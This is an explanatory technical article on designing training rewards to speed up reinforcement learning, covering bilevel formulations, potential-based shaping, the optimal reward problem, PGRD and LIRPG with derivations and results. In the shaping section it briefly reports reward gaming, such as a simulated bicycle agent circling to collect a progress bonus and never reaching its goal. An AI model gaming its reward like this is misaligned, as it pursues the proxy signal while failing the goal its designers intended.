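# Designing rewards to make reinforcement learning faster: two-level optimization and fidelity to the task

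## What is reward design for learning speed, and why is it a two-level problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high total of numerical rewards. A person usually writes the rule that assigns those rewards, and choosing that rule is called reward design. Some reward design aims to increase learning speed, so that the agent needs less experience before it does a task well. This work separates the task reward, which defines what the designer wants and which the designer uses to judge the agent, from the training reward, which the agent learns from. The two can be quite different, as long as the trained agent does well on the task.

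### A corridor with one reward at the end

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, studied a task small enough to follow by hand, a corridor of 60 cells. The agent starts in the leftmost cell, can step left or right, and finishes on reaching the rightmost. The cell it occupies is its *state* and the step it takes is its *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* adds up the rewards along the way and counts later ones for less:

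G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly future rewards lose weight; in the corridor it was 0.95. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

The obvious reward for this task is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which makes "always go right" the optimal policy. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere, while a *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives the reward on the 59th step, when discounting makes it worth 0.95⁵⁸, or about 0.051. If the agent wastes its first step, the reward is worth about 0.048. The best and worst first moves therefore differ in value by less than 0.003, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

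How would an agent find this out? One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, it nudges the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a small step size. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one (the "ε-greedy" rule). Policy gradient methods, the other family, adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. They move θ along the average of G × ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. This makes actions followed by a high return more likely.

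Both methods stall on the sparse reward until the agent first reaches the goal. If the table starts at zero, each update replaces a zero with a zero. In the policy-gradient formula, G is zero, so θ does not change either. Starting a neural network from small random values does not help for long, because, as *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, a run of zero rewards drives all its estimates towards zero. The agent therefore in effect moves left or right with equal probability. If it stays put when it hits the left wall, it needs 59 × 60 = 3,540 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 59 for a direct walk.

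That is slow but tolerable, and the plain corridor is a mild case. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) considers a chain in which any wrong step ends the attempt, so the number of attempts before the first success grows exponentially with the chain's length. A chain that requires 59 correct choices in a row would take 2⁵⁹ attempts, or more than 500 quadrillion. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) credits Whitehead (1991) with proving that, for one class of tasks, ε-greedy Q-learning needs a number of observations exponential in the distance to the goal.

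The first time the agent reaches the goal, only one entry in the table changes, the one for stepping right from the last cell before the goal. The value can move one cell further back only when the agent next passes through that cell. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) analyses the more favourable case of value iteration, which uses a model of the environment and updates every entry at once. With all values starting at zero in a deterministic task, value iteration finds the shortest path after as many sweeps as there are steps from start to goal, which is 59 here. A learning agent lacks this advantage because it updates only the entries for the steps it takes.

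### Rewards that help and rewards that mislead

Suppose the agent instead pays a penalty of 1 for every step until it arrives. The optimal policy is unchanged, since the shortest route is still the best. But the estimated value of each action the agent tries drops below that of the untried actions, which is still zero, so the agent tends to try actions it has not yet taken. Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that learning time under the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, while under the step penalty it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Sowerby and colleagues summarize this analysis and reproduce it on the corridor.

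More feedback does not always speed up learning, as the corridor shows. Sowerby and colleagues marked every third cell as a subgoal, 19 in all, and gave the agent a reward of −0.7 there instead of −1, with +1 at the goal. Going right was still optimal, but Q-learning was slower with these subgoals than with only a step penalty and a goal reward. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal worked much better than constant ones. A reward set separately for every cell could also work very poorly if it made the best action only slightly better than the alternative.

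Those rewards were slow but correct, whereas a careless bonus can change what the agent learns. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 0.1 each time it enters a certain cell 30 steps from the goal. From that cell, walking to the goal gives a discounted return of about 0.23, while stepping out and back in forever gives about 0.97, so the optimal policy is never to go to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells the standard real example, a simulated bicycle from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998). A bonus for making progress taught the agent to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching its destination.

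An extra reward of this sort, which a designer adds to the task reward to guide learning, is a *shaping reward*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that rules out the bicycle's trick. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives for a step from s to s′ the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

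This is *potential-based shaping*. Under standard conditions, it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential, because the agent loses on leaving a high-potential state what it gained on entering. Ng and colleagues argued that the known shaping "bugs" come from bonuses that lack this form.

In the corridor, a good potential for a cell is the best return available from it: 1 for the cell next to the goal, 0.95 for the one before, 0.95² before that, and 0 for the goal itself. With the resulting F added to the task reward, every step right earns exactly 0 and every step left earns less than 0 (about −0.022 from the cell 30 steps out). The agent no longer has to look 59 steps ahead, because the immediate reward is enough to identify the better move. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes this as cutting the delay to a single step, which makes learning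 trivial. However, writing down this potential requires solving the task first.

A guarantee about optimal policies also doesn't guarantee fast learning. Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a shaped task's solutions still solve the original task from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to learn. Existing theory covers the first question fairly well and the second only in special cases. The first question concerns *fidelity*, the degree to which policies that are optimal under the training reward are also optimal under the task reward. Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random rewards for a small grid world with a goal and a lava pit. Some 5,000 of them (0.05%) made the intended policy optimal, but the speed of Q-learning still varied widely among those 5,000, so a person or an algorithm has to choose between them.

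### The two-level problem

That choice has a nested structure. Write R for the task reward and J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under R. Let φ stand for whatever the designer can adjust in the training reward: the entries of a table, the weight on a human hint, the parameters of a neural network, even the text of a program. Write R_φ for the training reward that results, and Learn(φ) for the policy the agent ends up with after training on it. Then:

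- **Inner problem:** given φ, the agent trains on R_φ and arrives at the policy Learn(φ).
- **Outer problem:** choose φ to make J(Learn(φ)) as large as possible.

The agent gets no information about J during training unless R is part of R_φ. The designer influences the policy only by choosing the reward. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) formulates reward shaping this way, with the auxiliary reward at the lower level and the original environment at the upper one ("bilevel" is the usual term for "two-level" in optimization).

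The problem is difficult because Learn is an entire training run that includes random exploration, and no simple formula describes how its result shifts when φ changes slightly. Testing one candidate reward means training one agent, or several to average out the randomness.

Learn can also be ambiguous, because several policies may be optimal under the same training reward. If the training reward is 0 everywhere in the corridor, every policy is optimal, including "always right". This useless reward would then get a perfect score if we assumed that the agent learns whichever optimal policy does best on the task. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds a selection rule to the definition to resolve the ambiguity. Among the policies that are optimal under the training reward, the rule picks the most random one, as measured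 by entropy, with more weight on states the policy visits often. The all-zero reward then gets the same score as an agent that chooses its moves uniformly at random, as it should.

The designer can also change the reward during training. In each round of Devidze's general scheme, the designer picks a new reward based on the agent's current policy, and the agent then updates its policy using that reward.

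### What the outer problem scores

J(Learn(φ)) does not yet specify when the designer measures performance, and that timing determines whether the outer problem is about speed at all. For example, an agent trained with reward A might fail its first 50 attempts at the corridor and succeed in every later one. With reward B, it might fail the first 150 before succeeding every time. Each attempt that reaches the goal scores 1, with no discounting.

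| Outer objective | Reward A | Reward B | Does it measure speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task return after a fixed budget of 100 attempts | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The same after 200 attempts | 1 | 1 | No, the budget is too generous |
| Task return summed over 200 attempts | 150 | 50 | Yes |
| Task return at convergence | 1 | 1 | No |
| A computed stand-in for speed | a formula, no training run | a formula, no training run | Only as well as the formula predicts it |

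Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) state the summed version most clearly in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* They define an agent's lifetime as all its training from a random start to the end, across many episodes (single attempts at the task), and score a training reward by the task reward the agent collects over that lifetime. Early failures lower this score, so it favors rewards that make the agent learn quickly. They note that one could score the final episode instead, which is the fixed-budget objective, but report that optimizing the lifetime score sometimes works better even when the designer cares only about the return of single episodes.

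Return at convergence is a mathematically natural objective because a converged policy satisfies equations that one can differentiate. Yang and colleagues motivate reward shaping by noting that learning from sparse rewards is slow, but they score only the final policy. If the agent learns perfectly and both levels share one environment, this objective gives no reason to depart from the task reward R, because training on R already achieves the maximum return. The objective can still be useful for repairing a training reward that is partly wrong. Because no real training run converges completely, it may also favor rewards that teach faster, although speed is not part of the formula. Good results on this objective are weak evidence about speed unless the experiments also report learning curves.

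The same two-level structure can serve outer objectives other than learning speed. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets generalization by scoring each training reward on how well the resulting policy performs on validation levels that the agent did not train on.

Designers use stand-ins because running Learn takes a lot of computation. If a formula could score a reward directly, the designer could search through thousands of rewards without training any agents. Devidze says such a formula should measure *informativeness*, which is how readily a reward reveals good actions, and regards finding a measure that is both accurate and easy to optimize as a main difficulty of the field.

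Total training reward is a poor measure of learning speed when comparing reward functions, because an agent trained with larger rewards can accumulate a higher total without having learned more. Sowerby and colleagues instead count the time steps at which the agent's top-rated action agrees with the *target policy*, the behaviour the designer wants the training reward to make optimal.

### Who designs the reward

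Counting agreements with a target policy requires knowing that policy. Devidze's thesis sorts methods by this kind of knowledge. In *teacher-driven* design, an expert who knows a good policy, and usually its values too, writes rewards for a learner that does not. The linear-programming method of Sowerby and colleagues is teacher-driven because it takes the target policy and the rules of the environment as inputs.

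A designer who knows a good policy cannot always hand it to the learner. Devidze's leading examples are human learners in educational games and training simulators, who have to acquire the skill themselves. For them, a reward that a person can read may matter as much as one that speeds up learning. But if the designer has a complete solution and the learner is a program, copying the solution may well take less work than teaching it.

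In *agent-driven* design there is no expert, and the agent adjusts its own training reward as it learns, using the task reward it collects as evidence. This suits tasks nobody has solved, which are the ones people most want help with. The line between the two approaches is not sharp, as Devidze concedes, since a designer may have a rough guess at a potential without knowing the answer. The agent-driven approach also faces the corridor's original problem again when learning the training reward. Devidze notes that two prominent methods of this type struggle when rewards are extremely sparse, because they need some non-zero task reward before they can update the training reward. An agent that has never reached the end of the corridor has no evidence about which training reward would have got it there sooner.

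## Why can a different reward serve an agent better than the task's own reward?

Animals find many things rewarding that do not directly produce offspring, such as drinking, playing and exploring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explained this as the outcome of a two-level problem. Natural selection favors animals that reproduce more, while each animal learns from reward signals that its own brain produces. The signals that lead to the most offspring may also reward other things. Similarly, the reward that best helps a program achieve its designer's goal may also reward things other than that goal.

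### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto's *optimal reward problem* starts from an agent A, meaning a learning algorithm with all its settings, and a set of rewards that A could learn from. A fitness function F assigns a number to the whole history h of the agent's life, and a probability distribution gives the chance of meeting each environment E. The optimal reward is the member of the set with the highest average fitness:

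r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], where h is the history of A learning from r in a randomly drawn E.

Fitness takes the place of the task reward here, and r is the training reward. The agent starts each lifetime from scratch, so only the reward carries over from one lifetime to the next. Singh and colleagues therefore expected a good reward to capture what the environments have in common and leave the agent to learn the rest. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which presents a later theory of rewards, keeps the same split between designer and agent and also lets the designer observe things that the agent cannot.

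### Hungry-Thirsty

The first test was a 6×6 grid, which later researchers reused to study how people write rewards. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners change at random between lifetimes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step. The two corners are at least five moves apart, so an agent that walks from water to food has at best a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of still being able to eat when it arrives.

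The rewards in the search depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers between −1 and 1 described each one. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations. For each, they ran ε-greedy Q-learning agents for lifetimes of 75,000 steps in randomly drawn environments and averaged the fitness. They repeated this for several step sizes and exploration rates and kept the best average, so that no reward lost merely because the settings didn't suit it. The winner was:

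| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. If only food is rewarded, drinking is valuable only because it leads to a later meal, and Q-learning has to carry that value back along the whole route. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

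Every reward that beat the best food-only reward had such a penalty, but the penalty had to be about the right size. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, and at the agent's discount factor of 0.99 that relief is worth about 0.37, less than the 0.51 gained by eating a meal instead of staying hungry. With a penalty of 0.4, the same drink would be worth more than seven meals. Some rewards in the search overvalued drinking in this way, and their agents were rarely thirsty but ate too little.

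### Why limited agents benefit

A perfect learner gains nothing from a different reward, so only an agent that is limited in some way can benefit. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured that a better reward than the task's own exists for many environments and many kinds of limited agent. Their conjecture is less obvious, because an agent that is bad at maximizing one reward will often be bad at maximizing others.

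One test of this idea uses a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent, a bird, eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The task reward is 1 per worm. The agent learns a model of the environment and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, but it may need to look 8 steps ahead to see a worm. If it plans fewer steps ahead, it often predicts the same task reward in every direction and moves at random.

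The alternative reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. This bonus favors actions the agent has not tried recently, so the agent searches the grid systematically. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights on food and on the bonus separately for each planning depth. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the agent ignores all rewards, or at depth 8 and above, where the task reward already produced optimal behaviour. It helped a lot at the depths in between, and at some of them it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

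Other experiments gave the agent unlimited planning depth but a flawed picture of the world. In one, it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it had no memory of which corridors it had checked. In the Dark Room, it could not tell two neighbouring cells apart. In the Windy environment, a fan blew it away from the worm, but in its model, the worm's position did not affect the agent's movements. In the last two experiments, the reward included a penalty for visiting places where the model made errors. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

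| Environment | Random moves | Task reward | Best reward found | Reference agent without the flaw, or avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark Room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Windy | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

When the worm was hidden, an agent given the task reward did far worse than one that moved at random. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues report the same experiment over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. The agent ate 1.09 worms on average with the task reward and 409 with the best reward. They explain that the agent's model predicts food where it has found food before. Since a new worm never appears where the agent has just eaten, an agent that waits there for food will never get any.

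These results are about final performance, because the outer measure was the long-run average, which does not reflect how quickly the agent learned. Learning speed matters when the agent's experience is limited. Sorg and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line, and counted the steps a Q-learning agent needed to complete 50 episodes. Adding the tip's height to the reward reduced the number of steps at every resolution of the agent's value function except the coarsest.

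Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper gives a starker example, in which boxes contain food only during the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards slightly reduced the penalty for being hungry when a box was half-open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore learned to find and open boxes before food appeared, and could eat as soon as it did. They argue that potential-based shaping is a poor fit here, because its influence fades as the agent learns, so the habit of opening boxes might disappear before it became useful.

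The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, built a grid where a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm to the pond without eating it, which took Q-learning about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored worms and punished eating fish, because the agent had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favored fish. With the task reward, even after Sorg added the best constant to it, fishing was worthwhile only for lifetimes of about 40,000 steps or more. The worm-favoring reward has very low fidelity, since its optimal policy never eats fish, but it is the best of those searched for an agent whose lifetime is too short to benefit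 from fishing.

### A guarantee with conditions

If the search set includes the task reward, the best reward in the set can't do worse than the task reward on the outer measure, because the maximum over a set is at least as high as the value of any member. This holds for every agent, environment and outer measure, so searching wouldn't hurt a designer who could find the true maximum without using any data or computation.

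Finding a better reward takes experience. Running each of the 3,240 Hungry-Thirsty rewards for a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, before any repeats for other environments and settings. Such a search makes sense if many later agents will use the reward, as in evolution, but not if the designer wants to train one agent once. Sorg concedes that the thesis ignores the resources the search uses. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) defines *weak mitigation* as the existence of a better reward, and *strong mitigation* as the case where using part of a limited budget to search for one works better than using the whole budget on the task reward. The paper reports strong mitigation in several small domains and in the board game Othello. Its budget was processor time per decision, though, so the result does not show that the search saves experience.

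The guarantee also applies to true averages, which the designer must estimate from a finite number of runs. If all 3,240 rewards were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would exceed the true average by about 3.5 standard errors on average. Choosing a reward on one set of runs and scoring it on another removes this bias from the reported score, but the search may still pick the wrong reward. Sorg and colleagues did something close to this in the planning-depth experiment, searching with runs of 10,000 steps and then evaluating the chosen rewards over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

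Finally, the best reward is specific to one agent. In the fishing grid, a higher exploration rate makes it harder to carry a worm to the pond uneaten, so the agent must live longer before the best reward favors fish. An agent given the best reward for a 25,000-step lifetime will keep eating worms even if it lives for 50,000 steps. Rewards can still transfer sometimes. With the reward tuned for the Dark Room, an agent earned 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps in the Windy environment, close to the 80.6 it earned with the reward tuned there, but the same agent was used in both environments.

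### PGRD: learning the reward for a planner

Exhaustive search works only for rewards with a few adjustable numbers, so the 2009 study could find only simple rewards, as Zheng and colleagues note. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced the search with Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), a gradient method that improves the reward during a single agent lifetime.

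The agent has a model T(s′|s, a) of how likely each next state is, and it makes a new plan at every step by looking d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = R_φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′), with Q₀ = R_φ.

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. The agent then chooses each action with probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(τQ_d(s, a)), where a large τ makes it pick the best-looking action almost every time. Since the planner is a fixed procedure that turns the reward parameters φ into action probabilities, φ can be treated as the parameters of a policy. A standard policy gradient method can then adjust φ to increase the task reward, provided it can differentiate through the planner. Sorg and colleagues use a result by Neu and Szepesvári (2007), which gives the derivative by almost the same recursion:

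∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R_φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, a*),

where a* is the planner's best action in s′. In the experiments, R_φ was a weighted sum of features, such as food and the recency bonus. The derivative is then the discounted amount of each feature that the planner expects if it takes action a and follows its best plan afterwards. Each step of PGRD works as follows:

1. The agent plans with the current φ and takes an action a.
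2. It computes ∇ log π(a|s) = τ[∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ π(b|s)∇Q_d(s, b)], which compares the features expected after a with the average over all actions b.
3. It multiplies a running record z of earlier gradients by a factor β below 1 and adds the new gradient.
4. It observes the task reward r and changes φ by αrz, where α is a step size.

If actions expected to produce more of a feature tend to precede task reward, PGRD increases the weight on that feature. Sorg and colleagues proved that, with a fixed model and under some technical conditions, a version of PGRD that pulls the reward parameters φ slightly towards zero converges, typically to a local optimum. At depth 0, the planner doesn't use the model, and PGRD reduces to OLPOMDP, an existing policy gradient algorithm.

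The researchers tested PGRD on the worm grid, with some random movement added, for planning depths from 0 to 6. Six steps were enough to reach any worm, and at that depth adapting the reward brought no benefit. At every smaller depth, the PGRD agent ate more worms than an agent that kept the task reward, although both learned the same kind of model. A reward with a separate entry for every observation and action approached the optimum at all depths. A compact reward based on recency approached it faster at depths 3 to 5 but fell short of it below depth 3. These comparisons somewhat overstate PGRD's speed, because the researchers tuned α and β separately for each depth and the learning curves leave out the experience this took.

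A flexible enough reward can also compensate for an inaccurate model. For any table of action scores C(s, a), the reward C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max C(s′, a′) leads an unlimited planner to exactly those scores, however wrong the model T is. When Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a model without the walls between corridors, PGRD still reached optimal performance, but it took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning slowed learning further, and the agent that did not plan learned fastest.

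Like other agent-driven methods, PGRD cannot improve the reward until the agent has received some task reward. Sorg notes that exploration is effectively random when the goal lies beyond the planning horizon.

PGRD also depends on the agent being a planner. A planner recomputes its behaviour from φ at every step, so a change in φ has an immediate effect that the recursion can differentiate. The current behaviour of a Q-learning or policy gradient agent results from many past updates, each made with the reward in use at the time. Changing φ affects only later updates, and PGRD has no formula for how those updates will change the policy. Guo and colleagues extended PGRD to Atari games in 2016, but their agent was still a planner, using tree search with the game emulator as its model. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) identified learning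 agents as the open problem and addressed it with LIRPG, which differentiates through the agent's policy update.

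## How can an agent learn an extra reward by gradient while it trains?

LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), a method by Zheng and colleagues, trains a policy gradient agent on the reward r + λρ_φ(s, a), where r is the task reward, ρ_φ is a *learned intrinsic reward*, and λ is a fixed weight. A neural network inside the agent, with parameters φ, computes the intrinsic reward from the state s and action a. The agent trains its policy and the reward network together, in a single run on a single task. It updates the policy parameters θ to increase the combined reward, but updates φ to increase only the task reward.

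### The derivation

Each round starts with an episode played under the current policy. For every step t, the agent computes the task return from that step to the end, G_t, and the same discounted sum for the learned reward:

I_t = ρ_φ(s_t, a_t) + γρ_φ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + …

It then takes an ordinary policy gradient step on the weighted sum of the two, where α is the step size and Σ runs over the steps of the episode:

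θ′ = θ + α Σ (G_t + λI_t) ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

How would the new policy's task performance J(θ′) differ if φ had been slightly different? The reward parameters affect J only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

dJ(θ′)/dφ = (dθ′/dφ) · ∇J(θ′).

This is a *meta-gradient*, a derivative of task performance with respect to reward parameters that passes through the agent's own learning update. The old parameters θ and the task returns G_t do not depend on φ within the round, so only the learned reward contributes to dθ′/dφ:

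dθ′/dφ = αλ Σ (dI_t/dφ) ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

The remaining factor, ∇J(θ′), is the usual policy gradient for the task reward, taken at the new parameters. Estimating it directly would take a fresh episode under the new policy, and so two episodes per round. LIRPG reuses the old episode instead and corrects for the mismatch by *importance sampling*, which reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another:

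∇J(θ′) ≈ Σ G_t [π_θ′(a_t|s_t) / π_θ(a_t|s_t)] ∇ log π_θ′(a_t|s_t).

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take some action, that action counts double. The ratio corrects only for the action at step t. The states the agent visited and the rewards it collected later still come from the old policy, so the estimate is good only when the policy step was small. The agent multiplies the two factors, moves φ by the product times the reward's own step size η, and starts the next round from θ′.

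The learned reward at a given step appears in I_t for that step and every earlier one. LIRPG therefore raises the reward for an action if the task return would increase when that action and those leading up to it become more likely.

The derivation treats θ as a constant, although earlier versions of the learned reward helped to produce it. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, derived the full gradient, including the terms that run back through earlier updates, and showed that LIRPG is the special case that includes only the latest update. LIRPG therefore optimizes a reward only for its effect on the next policy step, whereas the lifetime objective in the 2019 paper by Zheng and colleagues includes the effect on all later learning.

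### One update by hand

A task with one state and two actions is small enough to calculate exactly. The good action earns a task reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, and the episode ends after either action. The policy has one parameter, the logit θ, and takes the good action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5. Both learned rewards, ρ_good and ρ_bad, start at 0, and α, λ and η are all 1.

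Averaged over the two actions, the policy step is

θ′ = θ + p(1 − p)[1 + ρ_good − ρ_bad] = 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

The probability of the good action rises to 0.562. The same formula gives the first factor of the meta-gradient, dθ′/dφ, which is 0.25 for ρ_good and −0.25 for ρ_bad. The other factor is the slope of task performance at the new logit, 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246. Their product, the meta-gradient, is about +0.062 for ρ_good and −0.062 for ρ_bad. After the reward step, the learned reward favors the good action by 0.123, so the next policy step uses a total reward difference of 1.123 instead of 1.

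The outer step enlarges the difference again in every later round, because the meta-gradient for ρ_good is positive for any policy that is not completely certain. It equals p(1 − p) times p′(1 − p′), where p′ is the probability after the policy step. The increases shrink as the policy gets closer to certain, so the difference levels off near 0.7 with η = 1 and would level off near 14 with η = 100. This limit depends on how fast the designer lets the reward change, not on the task.

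In this example, a learned difference of D has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the step size α by 1 + D. After ten rounds, the good action has a probability of 0.91 with the learned reward and 0.87 without it. Setting α to 1.5 instead of using the learned reward gives 0.92. In real tasks, which have many states, a learned reward can do more than a larger step size, since it can speed up learning in only some states or reward an action long before the task does. But a larger step size might also give part of any gain from LIRPG.

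Something must therefore also limit the size of the learned reward. Zheng and colleagues pass the network's output through a tanh function to keep it between −1 and 1. In the two-action task, this limits the learned difference to 2. The limit is looser over a long episode because the rewards add up. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the learned return I_t can range from −100 to 100 before the agent multiplies it by λ. Zhang and colleagues instead use a penalty that pulls the total learned reward over a stretch of experience towards the total task reward.

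*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, which train on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. It compares part of its learned shaping to an adaptive learning rate, because the shaping amplifies reward differences where the reward model is uncertain. A further penalty keeps the shaping close to the potential-based form. In the two-action task, that form would rule out the step-size effect, because both actions end the episode and would get the same potential-based reward.

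Estimating both factors from the same single episode distorts the average meta-gradients. If the agent took the bad action in that episode, the task return is 0, so the estimate of ∇J(θ′) is 0 and neither learned reward changes. If it took the good action, ρ_good gets a meta-gradient of 0.235 and ρ_bad gets none. The averages are then about +0.118 and 0, instead of the exact +0.062 and −0.062 above. Using a fresh second episode would give averages of +0.059 and −0.063, close to the exact values. The distortion arises because the same randomly chosen action affects both factors, and it shrinks as the agent averages over more experience in each round. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same chain rule to train a coefficient in the policy's loss, avoids this distortion by scoring the updated policy on a separate batch of data.

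### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method in which a second network, the critic, estimates returns to make the updates less noisy. They tested it on 15 Atari games, using the change in game score as the task reward. They chose games on which A2C was known to do well, but not to learn so fast that there was little room for improvement. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, in 5 runs per game. The agents with LIRPG did better than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on 9 of them, with scores normalized by human performance. Since both agents had the same amount of experience, these results are evidence about learning speed, measured by return after a fixed number of steps.

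The comparison gives LIRPG an advantage, though, because the researchers tuned it for each game and left plain A2C at its default settings. They tried six values of λ, from 0.003 to 0.05, and four values of another weight inside the reward module, then plotted the best result. On the same assumptions as for the Hungry-Thirsty search, picking the best of 24 equally good settings would inflate the result by about 1.9 standard errors on average. A win on all 15 games is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and the wins of more than 10% are stronger evidence. Because the researchers did not tune plain A2C's step size, the experiment also cannot show whether LIRPG's gains came from a better reward or a larger effective step.

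Two other baselines received a hand-written bonus. One added a constant reward for every step the agent stayed alive, which suits the many Atari games where survival leads to points. LIRPG beat it on 13 games, all except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, but the researchers had tuned this bonus on only two games and used the same value for all. The other baseline added an exploration bonus based on how often the agent had seen similar screens, and Zheng and colleagues report that LIRPG performed better than this one too.

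The researchers froze an agent from a good run of each game and recorded another 100,000 steps to see what the reward network had learned. The learned reward for most actions varied a lot during play, which rules out the simplest explanation of the gains, that the network had just learned a fixed preference for certain actions. The step-size explanation is still possible, because a reward that enlarges the existing differences between actions would also vary from state to state.

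The experiments with simulated robots give cleaner evidence. They used five walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with an agent trained by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. To make the tasks harder, the researchers withheld the task reward and delivered the accumulated total every 20 steps. The learned reward was available at every step, so it could reward an action immediately, which no change of step size could do. They trained each agent for a million steps with 10 random seeds and did not tune LIRPG for each task. LIRPG improved on plain PPO on four tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid) and did worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. It also beat a survival bonus tuned for each task on every task but HalfCheetah, where the two were about equal.

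In a further test, the policy trained on the learned reward alone, while the reward network still trained on the task reward. The results were similar to those with both rewards on three of the five tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A survival bonus alone could not have produced these results, because it doesn't reward moving forward, so the learned reward must contain information about the task itself. The similarity between the two versions is less surprising, because the researchers had multiplied the task reward by 0.01 and set λ to 1, so the learned reward may already have dominated the combined reward.

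Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with LIRPG and PPO on MuJoCo tasks without the delay, averaging over 5 trials. Their method feeds the reward network's parameters into a layer of the policy network instead of differentiating through a policy update. This lets the policy learn to respond to changes in the reward, and the gradient can flow back along that connection. By the end of training, their method was ahead of both others on every task. But on several tasks it did not lead during the first half of training, so a designer who had to stop early would not have gained from using it there.

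### When the agent almost never sees the task reward

Like PGRD, LIRPG cannot improve its reward until the agent has received some task reward, because the meta-gradient derived above is zero when every G_t is zero. The policy keeps changing in the meantime because its update also uses the learned reward. That reward comes from a network that still has its random initial parameters, so it can push the policy in any direction.

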